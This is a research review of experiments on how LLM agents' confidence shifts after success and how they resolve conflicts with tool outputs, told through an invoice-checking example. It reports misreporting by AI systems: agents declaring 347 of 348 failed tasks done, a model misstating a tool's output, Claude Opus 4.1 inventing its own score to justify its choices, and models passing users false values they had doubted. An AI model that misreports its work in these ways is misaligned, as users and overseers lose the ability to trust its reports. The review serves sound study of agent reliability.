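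The models usually reasoned less when other text came before the problem. In the most extreme case, Gemini 3 Flash Preview used 74% fewer tokens on the science questions after an earlier turn, and its accuracy slipped from 89.6% to 88.7%. Qwen3.5-27B used 40% fewer on the mathematics problems, and its accuracy fell from 74.5% to 67.0%. Kimi K2 Thinking, however, reasoned slightly longer on the mathematics problems after an earlier turn. In a closer test of two models with the Shakespeare extract, the losses were mainly on medium and hard problems, so an agent working through easy cases might show no sign of the change.

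Most of the missing reasoning was the model checking its work. In Qwen3-32B, an earlier turn shortened the reasoning before the first candidate answer by 5.5% and the reasoning after it by 21.1%. When Rodionov and colleagues inserted an instruction to check everything again, Gemma 4 31B's accuracy on the mathematics problems rose from 67.0% to 68.3% with the Shakespeare text still present, and to 71.8% with the text removed. These results cover checks within the model's own reasoning, not whether success also makes agents consult outside sources less.

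Irrelevant context also raised confidence. Rodionov and colleagues took reasoning that Qwen3-32B had produced for questions asked alone, cut it off shortly before the end, and asked the model how confident it was. They varied only the text before the question.

| Text before the question | Share of answers given top confidence |
|---|---|
| None | 62.0% |
| 128 tokens of irrelevant text | 68.0% |
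| An unrelated earlier turn | 78.4% |
| About 16,000 tokens of irrelevant text | 90.4% |

An agent that is more confident after twenty successes might be reacting to the length of its context rather than to the successes. To rule this out, a researcher would have to compare the twenty successes with an equally long history that carries no information about the agent's reliability.

### Nine contracts with reported results

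The programming-task experiment by Barkan and colleagues tests more directly how reported results affect confidence. They selected 271 tasks that every model in their original group had solved and 193 that every model had failed. They then built a sequence for each possible order of nine solvable and unsolvable tasks, which makes 2⁹, or 512, sequences. At every position, half of the sequences had a solvable task, regardless of what had come before. (Two models released later, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, received slightly adjusted sets of tasks.)

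Each task came as a contract that earned the model $1 if it succeeded and lost it $1 if it failed. The model first estimated its chance of success, then accepted or declined. Accepting every contract or declining every contract would earn nothing on average. A model that predicted perfectly which tasks it would solve would accept half of the contracts and earn an average of $0.50 per offer.

Models differed widely in what they learned over the nine contracts. The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 lowered their estimates, accepted far fewer contracts and earned much more. GPT-4.1 barely changed its estimates or decisions, and its profit stayed near zero. Many of the large models, like Claude Sonnet 3.5, cut back on contracts much more than they lowered their estimates. More capable models didn't always learn better, since Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models.

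The higher profits came mainly from declining more contracts. Discrimination, measured by AUROC, improved only slightly in most models and got worse in several smaller ones. The models that profited had become less overconfident, but not much better at predicting which tasks they would fail.

At the ninth contract, every model's average estimate was still above 50%. Barkan and colleagues call this continuing overconfidence, which is correct as a description of calibration, but it doesn't prove that the models updated badly. Suppose a model starts with an estimate of 0.80, weighted as if it came from ten earlier cases, and then sees four successes and four failures. The correct new estimate is (8 + 4)/18, or 0.67. Eight results are not enough to bring a reasonable prior down to 0.50. An estimate that hardly moves, like GPT-4.1's, is harder to defend, especially since the instructions warned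 that some of the contracts were very challenging.

Those instructions also make the drop in confidence harder to interpret. They told the models to take particular care to note contracts they had accepted and failed, because such failures showed overconfidence, but gave no similar advice about successes. A model that lowered its estimate may have been following this advice as much as weighing the evidence.

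The main results average over all the histories that could precede a given contract. A model with eight straight successes and a model with eight straight failures both count toward the average for the ninth contract, so the averages don't show how a streak affects a model.

Barkan and colleagues also grouped decisions by the model's profit so far, which is higher after more successes, and estimated how confident the model had to be to accept a contract. Most models' aversion to risk was roughly constant at every profit level from a $2 loss upward, and lower after heavier losses. This implies that after many successes these models needed about as much confidence to accept a contract as when they had broken even, and less after heavy losses. The analysis doesn't show whether winning had made the models more confident.

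### Confidence during a long software task

In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues tested ten models on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. A model could make up to 70 tool calls per task, and after each one it estimated its chance of solving the problem. The benchmark's tests ran only at the end, so until then the model's record consisted of its own account of its progress and the output of commands it had chosen to run.

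All the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became substantially less overconfident. The Sonnet models' discrimination improved during the early steps but later fell below its starting level. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would solve, but it also rose slowly on tasks they would fail. Bootstrapping, in which each apparently successful step adds to the agent's confidence, would produce this pattern, but the experiment can't establish that as the cause. The models with reasoning switched on did no better than the others.

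Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found a different pattern on 100 harder tasks from SWE-bench Pro. A second agent built on the same model, rather than the working agent itself, read the unfinished work at three points and estimated the chance of success. Another agent reviewed the finished patch (the set of code changes).

| Model | A quarter done | Half done | Three quarters done | Finished patch | Actual success |
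|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% | 27% |

Confidence fell steadily during the work, but at each point its average was nearly the same for the tasks that the agent would solve as for those it would fail, with a gap of no more than 0.05. Claude's confidence even fell slightly more on the tasks it solved. Between the first and last checkpoints, GPT-5.2-Codex's average confidence moved closer to its true success rate, and its calibration error (ECE) dropped from 0.32 to 0.19. But its AUROC stayed at 0.53, so its confidence still barely distinguished the tasks it would solve from those it would fail. Gemini was a partial exception, as its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64.

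The same models were much more confident about a finished patch than about work that was three quarters done. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking patch reassures the reviewer. In one task, an agent that had only read the problem estimated a 45% chance of success and named the main risk. After seeing the patch, the reviewer estimated 82%, but the patch failed. Across all three models, estimates made before any work began separated successes from failures slightly better than reviews of the finished patch, but with 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance.

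Confidence rose during the work in the Sonnet models and fell in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment. The models and tasks differed, and so did who judged confidence. The Sonnet models rated work they were still doing, while Kaddour and colleagues' reviewers read a transcript of someone else's work and were asked about signs of confusion. How confidence changes over a task may depend on who is asked and how, so results from a single way of asking are weak evidence of what long tasks do to a model's confidence.

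### Growing confidence without any results

Models can also become more confident without receiving any results. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025), ten models from early 2025 or before debated policy questions in pairs. After each of their three speeches, the debaters privately stated their chance of winning, without any feedback on how they were doing.

| Debate | After the first speech | After the last speech |
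|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 83.3% |
| Two copies of the same model | 64.1% | 75.2% |
| Two copies, told that the chance is exactly 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% |

Only one side can win, so the two sides' estimates of their own chances should add up to 100%. By the end of the debates between different models, they added up to 167% on average. A debater could reasonably become more confident after its opponent argued badly, but then the opponent should become less confident. Instead, both became more confident after reading the same earlier speeches.

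The debaters may have grown more confident because they counted their own arguments as evidence that they were winning. Prasad and Nguyen had no condition that would separate this from the effect of a longer context, which Rodionov and colleagues later found can raise confidence by itself. Either way, the debaters' confidence did not rise in response to success, but a similar rise in an agent that had just finished twenty tasks could easily be mistaken for such a response.

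In gambling experiments, wins at a slot machine are evidence about the machine, not about the player's reasoning. *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* had GPT-4.1 play slot machines, and the model's stated beliefs about them seem to have barely changed as it won and lost. When it played as a poor person for up to 50 rounds, its risk ratings had almost no correlation with the round number (0.03). This figure combines three machines, so a rise on one could hide a fall on another. But the model's fairness ratings also differed little between two of the machines, averaging 60 out of 100 for one that paid out half the time and 54 for one that paid out 35% of the time. The model had learned little about the odds from its wins and losses, so a bigger bet after a win would not show that its beliefs had changed.

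### An estimate and the evidence behind it

To update correctly, an agent needs to know both its current estimate of its reliability and how much evidence supports that estimate. Suppose two agents each estimate their reliability at 0.95, one from 20 cases and the other from 200. They would report the same confidence, but if each then fails twice, the first should lower its estimate to 19/22, or 0.864, and the second only to 190/202, or 0.941.

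Li and colleagues call the current estimate the content of a belief and the number of new observations it is worth its weight. Their coin-toss experiments, in which most models misjudged how much 64 past tosses should count, measured the weight from how the models responded to new tosses. They fitted the formula

new estimate = c + a × (old share of heads) + S × (new share of heads),

where a is the influence of the old tosses, S is the influence of the new ones and c is a constant. With m new tosses, the weight is m × a / S. For 64 old tosses and 16 new ones, an ideal observer has an a of 0.78 and an S of 0.195, which gives a weight of 64. A model with an a of 0.5 and an S of 0.4 treats the same 64 tosses as if they were 20.

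Li and colleagues took cases in which a model gave nearly the same estimate whether it saw a full list of 64 tosses or a summary of the counts, then added the same sixteen new tosses to each. In four of six models, the estimate moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far after the summary as after the full list. In Qwen3.8-27B, it moved 2.5 times as far after the full list. In Qwen3-32B, it moved about the same amount in both cases, though this depended on how the question was worded. Summarizing an agent's history could therefore leave its confidence unchanged but alter how it reacts to the next failure.

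Li and colleagues propose that these models work out an estimate afresh from the text each time instead of keeping a count of their evidence. This fits their finding that when they hid the first 48 of 64 tosses from the later part of the context in Llama-3.1-8B, the old tosses' influence on the estimate fell to 34% of what it had been, and the weight fell to 29%. It also fits the finding that models gave the tosses nearly the right weight once they reasoned and wrote out the counts. They then relied on the written counts even when they had miscounted.

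Li and colleagues also tested three models from late 2026. Gemini 4 Argon gave the 64 tosses a weight of 58 to 64 in either format, and Claude Opus 5.5 gave them a weight of 66. GPT-6 Sol gave the full list a weight of 67 to 72 but the summary only 39 to 49. Claude's reasoning could not be switched off, so it may have done well because it wrote out the counts first. The newest models are clearly better at this than most of the open-weight ones, but they can still give a summary too little weight.

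Suppose an agent has recorded in its notes a reliability of 0.95, based on 64 cases, and it then fails twice. The table shows its new estimate if it gives its notes the same weight that different models gave a summary of 64 tosses.

| Weight given to the 64 cases | Estimate after two failures |
|---|---|
| 9 (Qwen3.5-397B, lowest) | 0.777 |
| 39 (GPT-6 Sol, lower figure) | 0.904 |
| 64 (correct) | 0.921 |
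| 151 (Qwen3.8-27B, highest) | 0.938 |

GPT-6 Sol's error is less than two percentage points, which would seldom change a decision, while Qwen3.5-397B's is 14 points. But a model may treat its own successes differently from coin tosses. The experiments on models' confidence in their own work also used earlier models, up to GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5.

### Few experiments separate successes from failures

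Isolating the effect of success would require asking the same model the same question after four different contexts: a run of successes, a run of failures, the same answers not marked right or wrong, and unrelated text of the same length. Sinha and colleagues varied how many past answers were right, but they didn't mark the answers and measured only accuracy. Gumaan paired the same call with messages reporting failure, success or neither, but measured only how likely very small models were to repeat the call. Rodionov and colleagues varied the length of the context, but included no reports of success or failure in it.

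Barkan and colleagues' sequences already allow part of the missing comparison. Of the 512 sequences, 32 begin with four solvable tasks and 32 with four unsolvable ones. Among models that accepted all four, comparing confidence on the fifth contract would show how the effect of four straight successes differs from that of four straight failures. Only two sequences begin with eight solvable tasks, too few to study a longer streak. But each run took half an hour or less, so a version with longer streaks would take little time.

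## Whether models side with themselves or with the tool

On the twenty-first invoice, the agent has to choose between its own total of €4,310 and the ledger's €4,130. In experiments on such conflicts, some models ignored correct tool results, while others gave up their own correct answers for false ones.

### Correct tool results that models ignored

*When to Trust Tools?* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) studied small open models that solve math problems partly by writing short programs, which outside software runs. A language model checked more than 32,000 of their solutions for contradictions between the reasoning and the program's output. Among the wrong solutions, 40% to 60% contained a contradiction. In more than half of the contradictions, the model solving the problem had kept its own conclusion.

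In one example, a model had to find the square of the smallest distance between the origin and the curve y = ½x² − 9. Its program returned the correct answer, 17, but the model answered 18, the result of its own reasoning. Xu and colleagues call this error "Tool Ignored". It accounted for at least 15% of the wrong answers for each of four models on each of four sets of problems.

These shares cover only wrong answers, so they don't show how often a model ignores a correct tool. Cases where a model accepted a correct program's output aren't counted, because the model's answer was right. The instructions may also have encouraged some models to reject the program's output, since those for two of the models included the line "you can choose to believe or not believe it".

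Xu and colleagues' remedy, adaptive tool trust calibration (ATTC), uses the model's confidence in the program it has just written:

C = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Here n is the number of tokens in the program, and each p is the probability the model gave to its most likely token at that point. If C is at least 0.96, the software inserts a sentence telling the model to believe the output. Otherwise, the sentence tells it to consider improving the program or changing its reasoning. Suppose a model is certain of every token except one, to which it gives a probability of 0.5. C is 0.93 if the program has ten tokens, so the software tells the model to consider changes, but 0.97 if it has twenty, so the software tells the model to believe the output.

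ATTC raised the average accuracy of eight models by 4.1 to 7.5 percentage points without retraining them. One model improved from 30.1% to 46.7% on one set of problems, but only from 82.1% to 83.2% on another. Accuracy fell when Xu and colleagues set the threshold so low that the model always trusted its programs.

ATTC suits this kind of tool because the software runs each program as written, so a wrong output usually means that the model wrote a wrong program. The model's confidence in its program is evidence of whether the program is right. But the invoice agent's confidence in how it worded a ledger lookup is almost no evidence of whether the ledger is right.

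A model can also side with itself by misreporting what the tool returned. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 devotes a section to this problem. If the invoice agent wrote that the ledger showed €4,310, its account would no longer show the conflict, and its record would include a success that the ledger had not confirmed.

### False tool results that models accepted

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, put false content into the tool results given to 14 models. The models used web search to answer factual questions, a second model to summarize documents, and a code executor to do arithmetic. The adoption rate is how often the false content reached the final answer. The override rate is the adoption rate on questions the model usually answered correctly without the tool.

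| Tool | Adoption of plausible errors | Override of correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Document summaries | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 35.5% | 33.5% |

In one example, all 14 models knew that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several answered "Albert II" after reading false search results. Newer and larger models did better, but GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 still adopted about half of the plausible false search results, with override rates of 33% to 40%.

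Skill at the task did not predict how well a model resisted false tool results. GPT-5.4-nano and Muse Glimmer-30B each got about 93% of the arithmetic right without a tool. When the code executor returned false results on problems they could solve, GPT-5.4-nano adopted 60.2% of those results and Muse Glimmer-30B only 4.7%.

Dropping a correct answer can still be a reasonable decision. Suppose a model gets 93% of sums right and has learned that code executors are right 99.9% of the time. By the odds rule, its own answer has only about a 1% chance of being right when the two conflict, so it should accept the executor's result. It does badly in this experiment because every executor result is false, which it can't predict.

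That defense doesn't cover obviously wrong results. One altered search result named "11" as the German chancellor, and models adopted such unrelated answers 12.6% of the time. They also adopted 24.5% of arithmetic results that were off by a factor of more than two, which a rough estimate would have caught. Some agents questioned a result in their reasoning and even stated the correct value, then gave the user the false one without a warning. Telling models to verify results made them adopt fewer false ones from all three tools and largely preserved accuracy when the tools were right.

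Models adopted false arithmetic results much more often when they came from the code executor than when the same numbers came from the user or appeared as background text.

### When a tool is worse than none

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blindly Trust It*, measured how much bad tool results hurt an agent's performance compared with a fallback. They kept the agent, its instructions and its available actions the same, and changed only whether the tool returned faithful evidence, misleading evidence or none. They tested the agent on questions that require several facts (HotpotQA), claims to verify (FEVER) and math word problems (GSM8K), for which it had a calculator. The HotpotQA scores measure word overlap with the correct answer, and the others measure accuracy.

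| Model and task | Faithful | None | Misleading | Break-even reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 | 44% |
| GPT-4o, HotpotQA | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, FEVER | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 | 77% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 83.0 | 52.0 | 14.0 | 55% |

The last column follows from the other three. If a tool is faithful throughout some episodes and misleading throughout the rest, the agent does equally well with and without it when the share of faithful episodes is

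(none − misleading) / (faithful − misleading).

On HotpotQA, GPT-4o needs a much more reliable tool than Qwen2.5-7B does, mainly because GPT-4o performs much better without one. An agent that has become more reliable should likewise require more reliability from its tools, unless it can tell when they are wrong.

The very low scores may overstate how much the agents believed the misleading evidence. FEVER has only a few possible labels, so guessing would score well above 11%. Some agents may have run out of steps or sensibly reported that the evidence was insufficient.

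Agents did much better when faithful evidence arrived later. With misleading evidence only at the start, Qwen2.5-7B scored 39.1 on HotpotQA. *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong* reports a similar result from 3,175 runs in which one important tool result was false and all later ones were genuine. Agents still reached the correct answer in 87.5% of the judged runs. In 54.8% they did so without acknowledging that the earlier evidence was wrong. They often noticed missing or plainly irrelevant evidence, but usually missed false evidence that read well. All the runs used tasks the agent had originally completed successfully, so recovery may be harder on tasks nearer the limit of its ability.

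### Tools that overturned correct answers

A tool can lead a model away from a correct answer even when the tool is right. *When Tools Hurt LLM Reasoning* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a multiple-choice question about the number of ways to choose 82 items from 85. Without tools, the model gave a probability of 0.99 to the correct option, that 98,770 and an equivalent formula were both right. A Python calculation then showed that the two were equal. The model switched to an option with only the number, again with a probability of 0.99, reasoning that a single value was more direct.

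Zhao and colleagues compared runs with and without tools on four benchmarks. For Qwen3-Coder-30B, they split cases by whether the model gave the correct answer a higher probability without tools than would be expected from its other tool-assisted runs on the same question.

| Stronger support for the correct answer | Cases | Average change with tools | Right answers turned wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
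| Without tools | 13,756 | −11.3 points | 15.2% |
| With tools, or equal | 70,591 | +22.7 points | 0.5% |

Across all cases, tools raised the probability of the correct answer by about 17 points, so the harm is confined to a minority. The comparison itself also produces part of the contrast, because if other tool-assisted runs on a question went badly, the next one probably will too, and a high probability has further to fall than a low one. To allow for this, Zhao and colleagues shuffled the changes among questions of similar difficulty. In the first group, the probability of the correct answer then fell from above one half to below it in 10.2% of cases, compared with 15.3% in the real data. Starting confidence and difficulty therefore account for much of the harm, but not all.

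The way information is presented explains some of the rest. Zhao and colleagues took misleading clues from cases where tools had done harm and gave the same clues to three models in different frames, with the tools switched off. The models abandoned their correct answers in 49.8% of cases when the clue appeared as a tool result, 44.1% when it appeared as context, and 69.2% when the prompt framed it as reflection. When the clue appeared as a tool result and the prompt limited that result's authority, they did so in 19.1% of cases. The clues were the same in every frame, so a model that weighed only their content would have changed its answer equally often in each.

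Their controller, CASE (conflict-aware asymmetric expansion), has the model answer once with tools and once without. It measures how settled each answer is by

certainty = 1 − H / log K,

where K is the number of options and H is the entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over them. With four options, a model that gives one option 0.97 and the others 0.01 each has a certainty of 0.88. If it gives one option 0.70 and the others 0.10 each, its certainty is 0.32. When the two answers differ, the more certain one wins. If the budget allows more attempts, CASE runs them on the side that is losing.

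When a model's first answers with and without tools differed, CASE picked the correct one in 34% to 39% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 21% to 29% for an existing method based on confidence. These figures are low partly because both answers were often wrong. CASE kept 60% to 81% of the answers that were right only without tools and accepted 51% to 71% of those that were right only with tools. Over all questions, it scored 3.8 percentage points higher than the existing method, but it showed no improvement on the graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond.

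Certainty is a limited guide to whether an answer is right, because the models were often certain of wrong answers. Among wrong tool-assisted answers whose evidence was irrelevant or contradictory, 98.2% had a probability of at least 0.8. CASE adds an answer that the tool hasn't influenced. The invoice agent also has such an answer if it adds up the lines before it looks at the ledger.

### Why the results point both ways

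The results of these experiments differ partly because the researchers chose different cases. Xu and colleagues searched wrong answers for cases where the tool had been right, which reveals almost only models that trust the tool too little. Yang and colleagues made every altered result false, so trusting the tool could only do harm, and their test reveals almost only too much trust. To find out whether a model trusts a tool too much overall, researchers would have to make the tool right at a known rate and count both kinds of mistake.

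The form of the evidence probably matters as well. A search result or a calculator often gives the model an answer it can copy, while the model has to interpret a laboratory measurement before using it. According to Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?*, Kevin Jablonka, N.M. Anoop Krishnan and their colleagues labeled every step of 619 scientific reasoning tasks that agents had attempted, such as identifying the chemicals in a solution. The agents ignored evidence at least once in 68% of the tasks, and used contradictory evidence to change their output in only 26%. A long task offers many chances to ignore something, so the 68% is weak evidence of how an agent treats any one result.

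The experiments also differed in whether the model could see its own answer when it received the tool's result. In Xu and colleagues' transcripts, the model's reasoning came before the program's output and stayed in the context. Yang and colleagues collected the models' unaided answers in separate runs, so a model reading false search results could not see its unaided answer.

### Showing a model its own earlier answer

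Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, asked models which of two latitudes belonged to a city, then told them what another model had supposedly answered and how accurate that model was. The researchers made up this other model, so they could choose its answer and stated accuracy. In some conditions the tested models could see their own first answer, and in others the researchers replaced it with "xx".

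When the advice contradicted its first answer, Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 85.0% of the time if the first answer was hidden and 39.2% of the time if it was shown. Seeing the first answer also raised the model's confidence in it by about 21 percentage points, although that answer gave no new information about the city.

When its answer was hidden, Gemma gave opposing advice far too much weight. In a choice between two options, a model should switch only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence. The table compares that threshold with the confidence at which Gemma switched half the time.

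| Stated accuracy of the adviser | Correct switching point | Gemma's switching point |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

Gemma usually followed an adviser with 50% accuracy, which is no better than a coin flip, even when it had 70% confidence in a different answer. On average, opposing advice moved Gemma's confidence 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule allows, while supporting advice moved it by about the right amount. For example, a model with 80% confidence should fall to 63% when an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees. If its confidence fell 2.58 times as far, it would drop to 37% and the model would change its answer.

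When Gemma could see its answer, the two biases partly canceled each other out. After opposing advice, its confidence in the first answer was on average 9 points too high, compared with 30 points too low when the answer was hidden. A model can therefore come close to the right decision because two errors offset each other, and a change in the context that removes one error can make the decision worse.

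The attachment disappeared when the researchers told Gemma that the visible answer came from a different model. Gemma then changed the answer about as often when it could see it (33.2%) as when it could not (31.3%). In an easier task, Gemma corrected 74.5% of the wrong answers that the researchers displayed as its own, so it was not simply copying.

Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4o and o1-preview also stuck with answers they could see. All of these models date from early 2025 or before, and nobody has established how large the effect is in current agents. If the effect persists, the invoice agent would be more likely to keep €4,310 when it can see that it wrote that total itself, and less likely after a summary that omits the total or attributes it to another agent, even though neither change is evidence about the invoice.

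### The weight on a model's prior answer

Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, propose a formula that separates how strongly a model holds its own view from how strongly outside evidence pushes it. Before the evidence arrives, the model gives probability q to each possible answer, and afterward it gives probability p. For a tool's answer v and any other answer y,

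log [p(v) / p(y)] = w × log [q(v) / q(y)] + φ.

The first term is the model's earlier preference between the two answers, multiplied by a weight w. The second, φ, is the effect of the evidence on v.

A Bayesian gives its earlier preference a weight of exactly 1. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds before the evidence by the strength of the evidence, which in logarithms means adding φ to the earlier preference. Any other weight would overcount or undercount that preference. The source's reliability affects only φ, which for a Bayesian also depends on the kinds of mistakes the source makes. If a tool hardly ever makes the particular error that would produce v, then v is stronger evidence.

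Kawada and Kellis tested twelve models in eight domains, and every weight they measured was below 1. For the nine models given arithmetic problems, the weights ranged from 0.20 to 0.65. The same source could therefore improve a weak model's answers but worsen those of a strong model, which was discarding a better answer.

A low weight would also reduce the effect of a good record. Suppose the invoice agent starts with a prior worth ten cases, so the twenty confirmed successes raise its odds of being right from 9 to 29. Suppose also that the ledger is 95% reliable, which multiplies the odds that the ledger's total is right by 19. The table shows the probability the agent would then assign to its own total.

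| Weight on the agent's earlier view | Before the streak | After the streak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (Bayesian) | 32% | 60% |
| 0.65 | 18% | 32% |
| 0.20 | 8% | 9% |

At either of the measured weights, the agent would accept the ledger's total before and after the streak. This is only an illustration, since it assumes that the streak's full effect carries over to the agent's confidence in this total and that the agent judges the ledger correctly. The measured weights also don't mean that models defer to every tool, because a model with a low weight just becomes less decided when φ is small.

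In another experiment, *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* gave three small reasoning models multiple-choice questions with hints such as "A professor thinks the answer is (X)." For answers the models already gave between 10% and 90% of the time, the weight on the earlier preference was between 0.9 and 1.1. The hints appeared in the user's message, and Kawada and Kellis also measured higher weights for a user's statement than for a tool result with the same value. The models also reasoned before they answered. It is therefore unsettled whether models generally discount their own view too much, but the tool-result case is closer to the ledger.

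Kawada and Kellis also found that models were more easily persuaded by mistakes they were already inclined to make. Suppose a calculator reports 137 for 4 × 28 + 15, which is actually 127. The last digit is right, so checking only that digit won't reveal the error, and a model that already leans toward 137 will accept it more readily than some other wrong value. A tool that shares the agent's typical errors is therefore doubly risky, because it produces those errors and the agent is more likely to accept them.

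Models that could detect an error did not reliably avoid using it. Kawada and Kellis asked models to judge a proposed answer and, in separate trials, to solve the same problem with that answer supplied. On logic problems, the models adopted 93% to 100% of the wrong answers that they had correctly rejected when judging them. On scientific problems, the figure reached 99.4%. An agent that can recognize a bad ledger entry when asked may still enter it. It is safer to make the check a separate step and have the surrounding software act on the verdict.

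### Stated accuracy and past results

Models differ greatly in how much a source's reliability changes its influence on them. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, a hint from a professor moved answers more than one from a friend, but a friend and a dog had almost the same effect. Two of the models also saw hints from a predictor with a stated accuracy. If the predictor is right with probability r and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random, its hint should multiply the odds of the suggested answer by 3r / (1 − r). The hint should therefore have no effect at 25% accuracy, where this factor equals 1, and should rule the answer out at zero accuracy. In both cases the models became substantially more likely to choose the suggested answer. Warnings not to trust the source weakened the effect but didn't remove it. The models responded correctly to the words "the answer is not (X)",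 so they could use negative evidence when a hint stated it directly.

In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) gave models a source's past results instead of a stated accuracy. Two sources disagreed about a fact, and one had a better history of matching later verified records. They then swapped the two histories and left everything else the same. A model that always sided with the source with the better history would reverse its choice every time, an effect of 100 percentage points.

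| Model | Identified the better source | Effect of swapping the histories |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 6.3 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100.0% | 73.0 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100.0% | 88.3 points |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100.0% | 100.0 points |

Putting a track record in the context does not ensure that a model will use it. All six models could say which source had the better record, but their choices ranged from ignoring it to following it every time. Some of the models that made little use of past results relied on other signs of quality. For example, GPT-5.4 responded strongly to whether reports came from independent observations. Instructions can also change how much a model uses the record. For two Qwen models with 27 billion weights, adding an explicit principle for weighing evidence increased the effect of source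 history by 39 and 47 points compared with a structured list of the same facts.

### The Delegate Game

Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, tested whether models weigh their own ability against a teammate's. In the Delegate Game, a model first sees 50 questions, its own earlier answers, and whether the teammate got each question right. It doesn't see the teammate's answers, and it isn't told whether its own were right. It then chooses whether to answer each new question itself or delegate it to the teammate, with the aim of getting as many right as possible between them.

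Almost all of the models delegated more often when the teammate had a better record. Some were still very reluctant to delegate to a teammate that had been right every time, and OpenAI's models consistently leaned toward answering themselves. Models were somewhat more likely to answer questions they had got right in an earlier test, but after Ackerman controlled for visible signs of difficulty, the correlation between answering a question and having got it right earlier was never above about 0.3. Only Claude Sonnet 3.5 raised the team's score above what the better team member would have scored alone, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points on two of the four sets of questions.

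Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes explained its decisions, and it made up a score for itself when it did. The teammate's real score was 40%, which the model estimated fairly well at 36% to 38%. It had no information about its own score, but claimed 22% in one explanation, 64% in two others and 36% in a fourth. It delegated when it claimed 22% and answered when it claimed 64%. Ackerman suggests that the model either made up a score to justify its decision or based its decision on the made-up score. Either way, an agent's claim that it has been right twenty times is not evidence that it has been, or that such a count led to its choice.

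### An agent's own record in a conflict

No published experiment appears to have varied an agent's record of confirmed successes and measured whether the agent then sides with itself or with a tool that contradicts it.

Results from related experiments suggest conflicting predictions. If models treat themselves like any other source, GPT-6 Sol's choices should depend heavily on its own record and Qwen3.8-27B's hardly at all. If models discount their earlier view as much as Kawada and Kellis measured, even a record that raises their confidence may seldom change a decision. And if models tend to keep answers they can see, an agent with twenty of its own totals in the context might favor its own totals over the ledger, whether those twenty were right or wrong. An experiment would therefore have to keep the same answers visible and change only whether they are marked right or wrong.

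The Delegate Game could supply part of the missing evidence, because its design also allows the model to receive feedback on its own 50 answers. A researcher could hold the teammate's score at 60% and report the model's own score as 40% in some games and 80% in others. The model would still choose before seeing the teammate's answer, whereas the invoice agent can see both totals when it chooses.

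## Why agents check less after they have succeeded

An agent can discover a conflict with the ledger only if it checks the ledger, and success can make it check less often. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) let agents use a tool successfully, changed the tool without telling them, and recorded whether they checked it before using it again.

### One renamed field, call by call

In one run, a user asks an agent to schedule an event with Frank and Paul. The agent calls the calendar's create-event tool and puts the two names in a field called "attendees". The calendar accepts the call and stores the event correctly.

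The calendar then switches to a version that calls the field "guests". The user asks for a second event, a security review with Grace and Erin. The agent receives the new tool definition, which lists "guests", but writes "attendees" again. The calendar ignores the unknown field, returns the usual acceptance message and stores an event with no participants. The agent tells the user that the event is scheduled. The same model used "guests" and succeeded when it had no earlier task in its context.

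The agent could have avoided this by searching the documentation before the call, or corrected it by reading the event back afterward.

### Three kinds of experience

Xu and colleagues built a calendar, a task list and a mail client, each in pairs of versions that differed in one detail. Some differences, like the renamed field, appeared in the tool definition. Others changed what a number meant, such as whether priority 1 is the highest or the lowest. Six models did the same final tasks with no earlier task, after a success on the same version (valid experience), or after a success on the other version (outdated experience). The documentation was either complete or gave only a number's range.

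| Documentation and type of change | No experience | Valid experience | Outdated experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete, meaning of a number | 63% | 100% | 23% |
| Complete, fields listed only there | 100% | 100% | 26% |
| Complete, fields also in the tool definition | 100% | 100% | 49% |
| Complete, meaning of a number | 88% | 100% | 42% |

With incomplete documentation, experience adds 37 points if the tool stays the same and subtracts 40 if it changes. An agent would therefore do better with experience unless the tool changed in about half of cases or more.

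Agents without experience searched the documentation in every run where only the documentation listed the fields. Agents with experience, valid or outdated, searched before their first write in at most 6% of runs. With complete documentation, they reported 347 of 348 failures as done, so their records would have gained 347 false successes. A second model reading the transcript might not catch these false reports. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) reports that model judges also treat an agent's confident wording as evidence of success.

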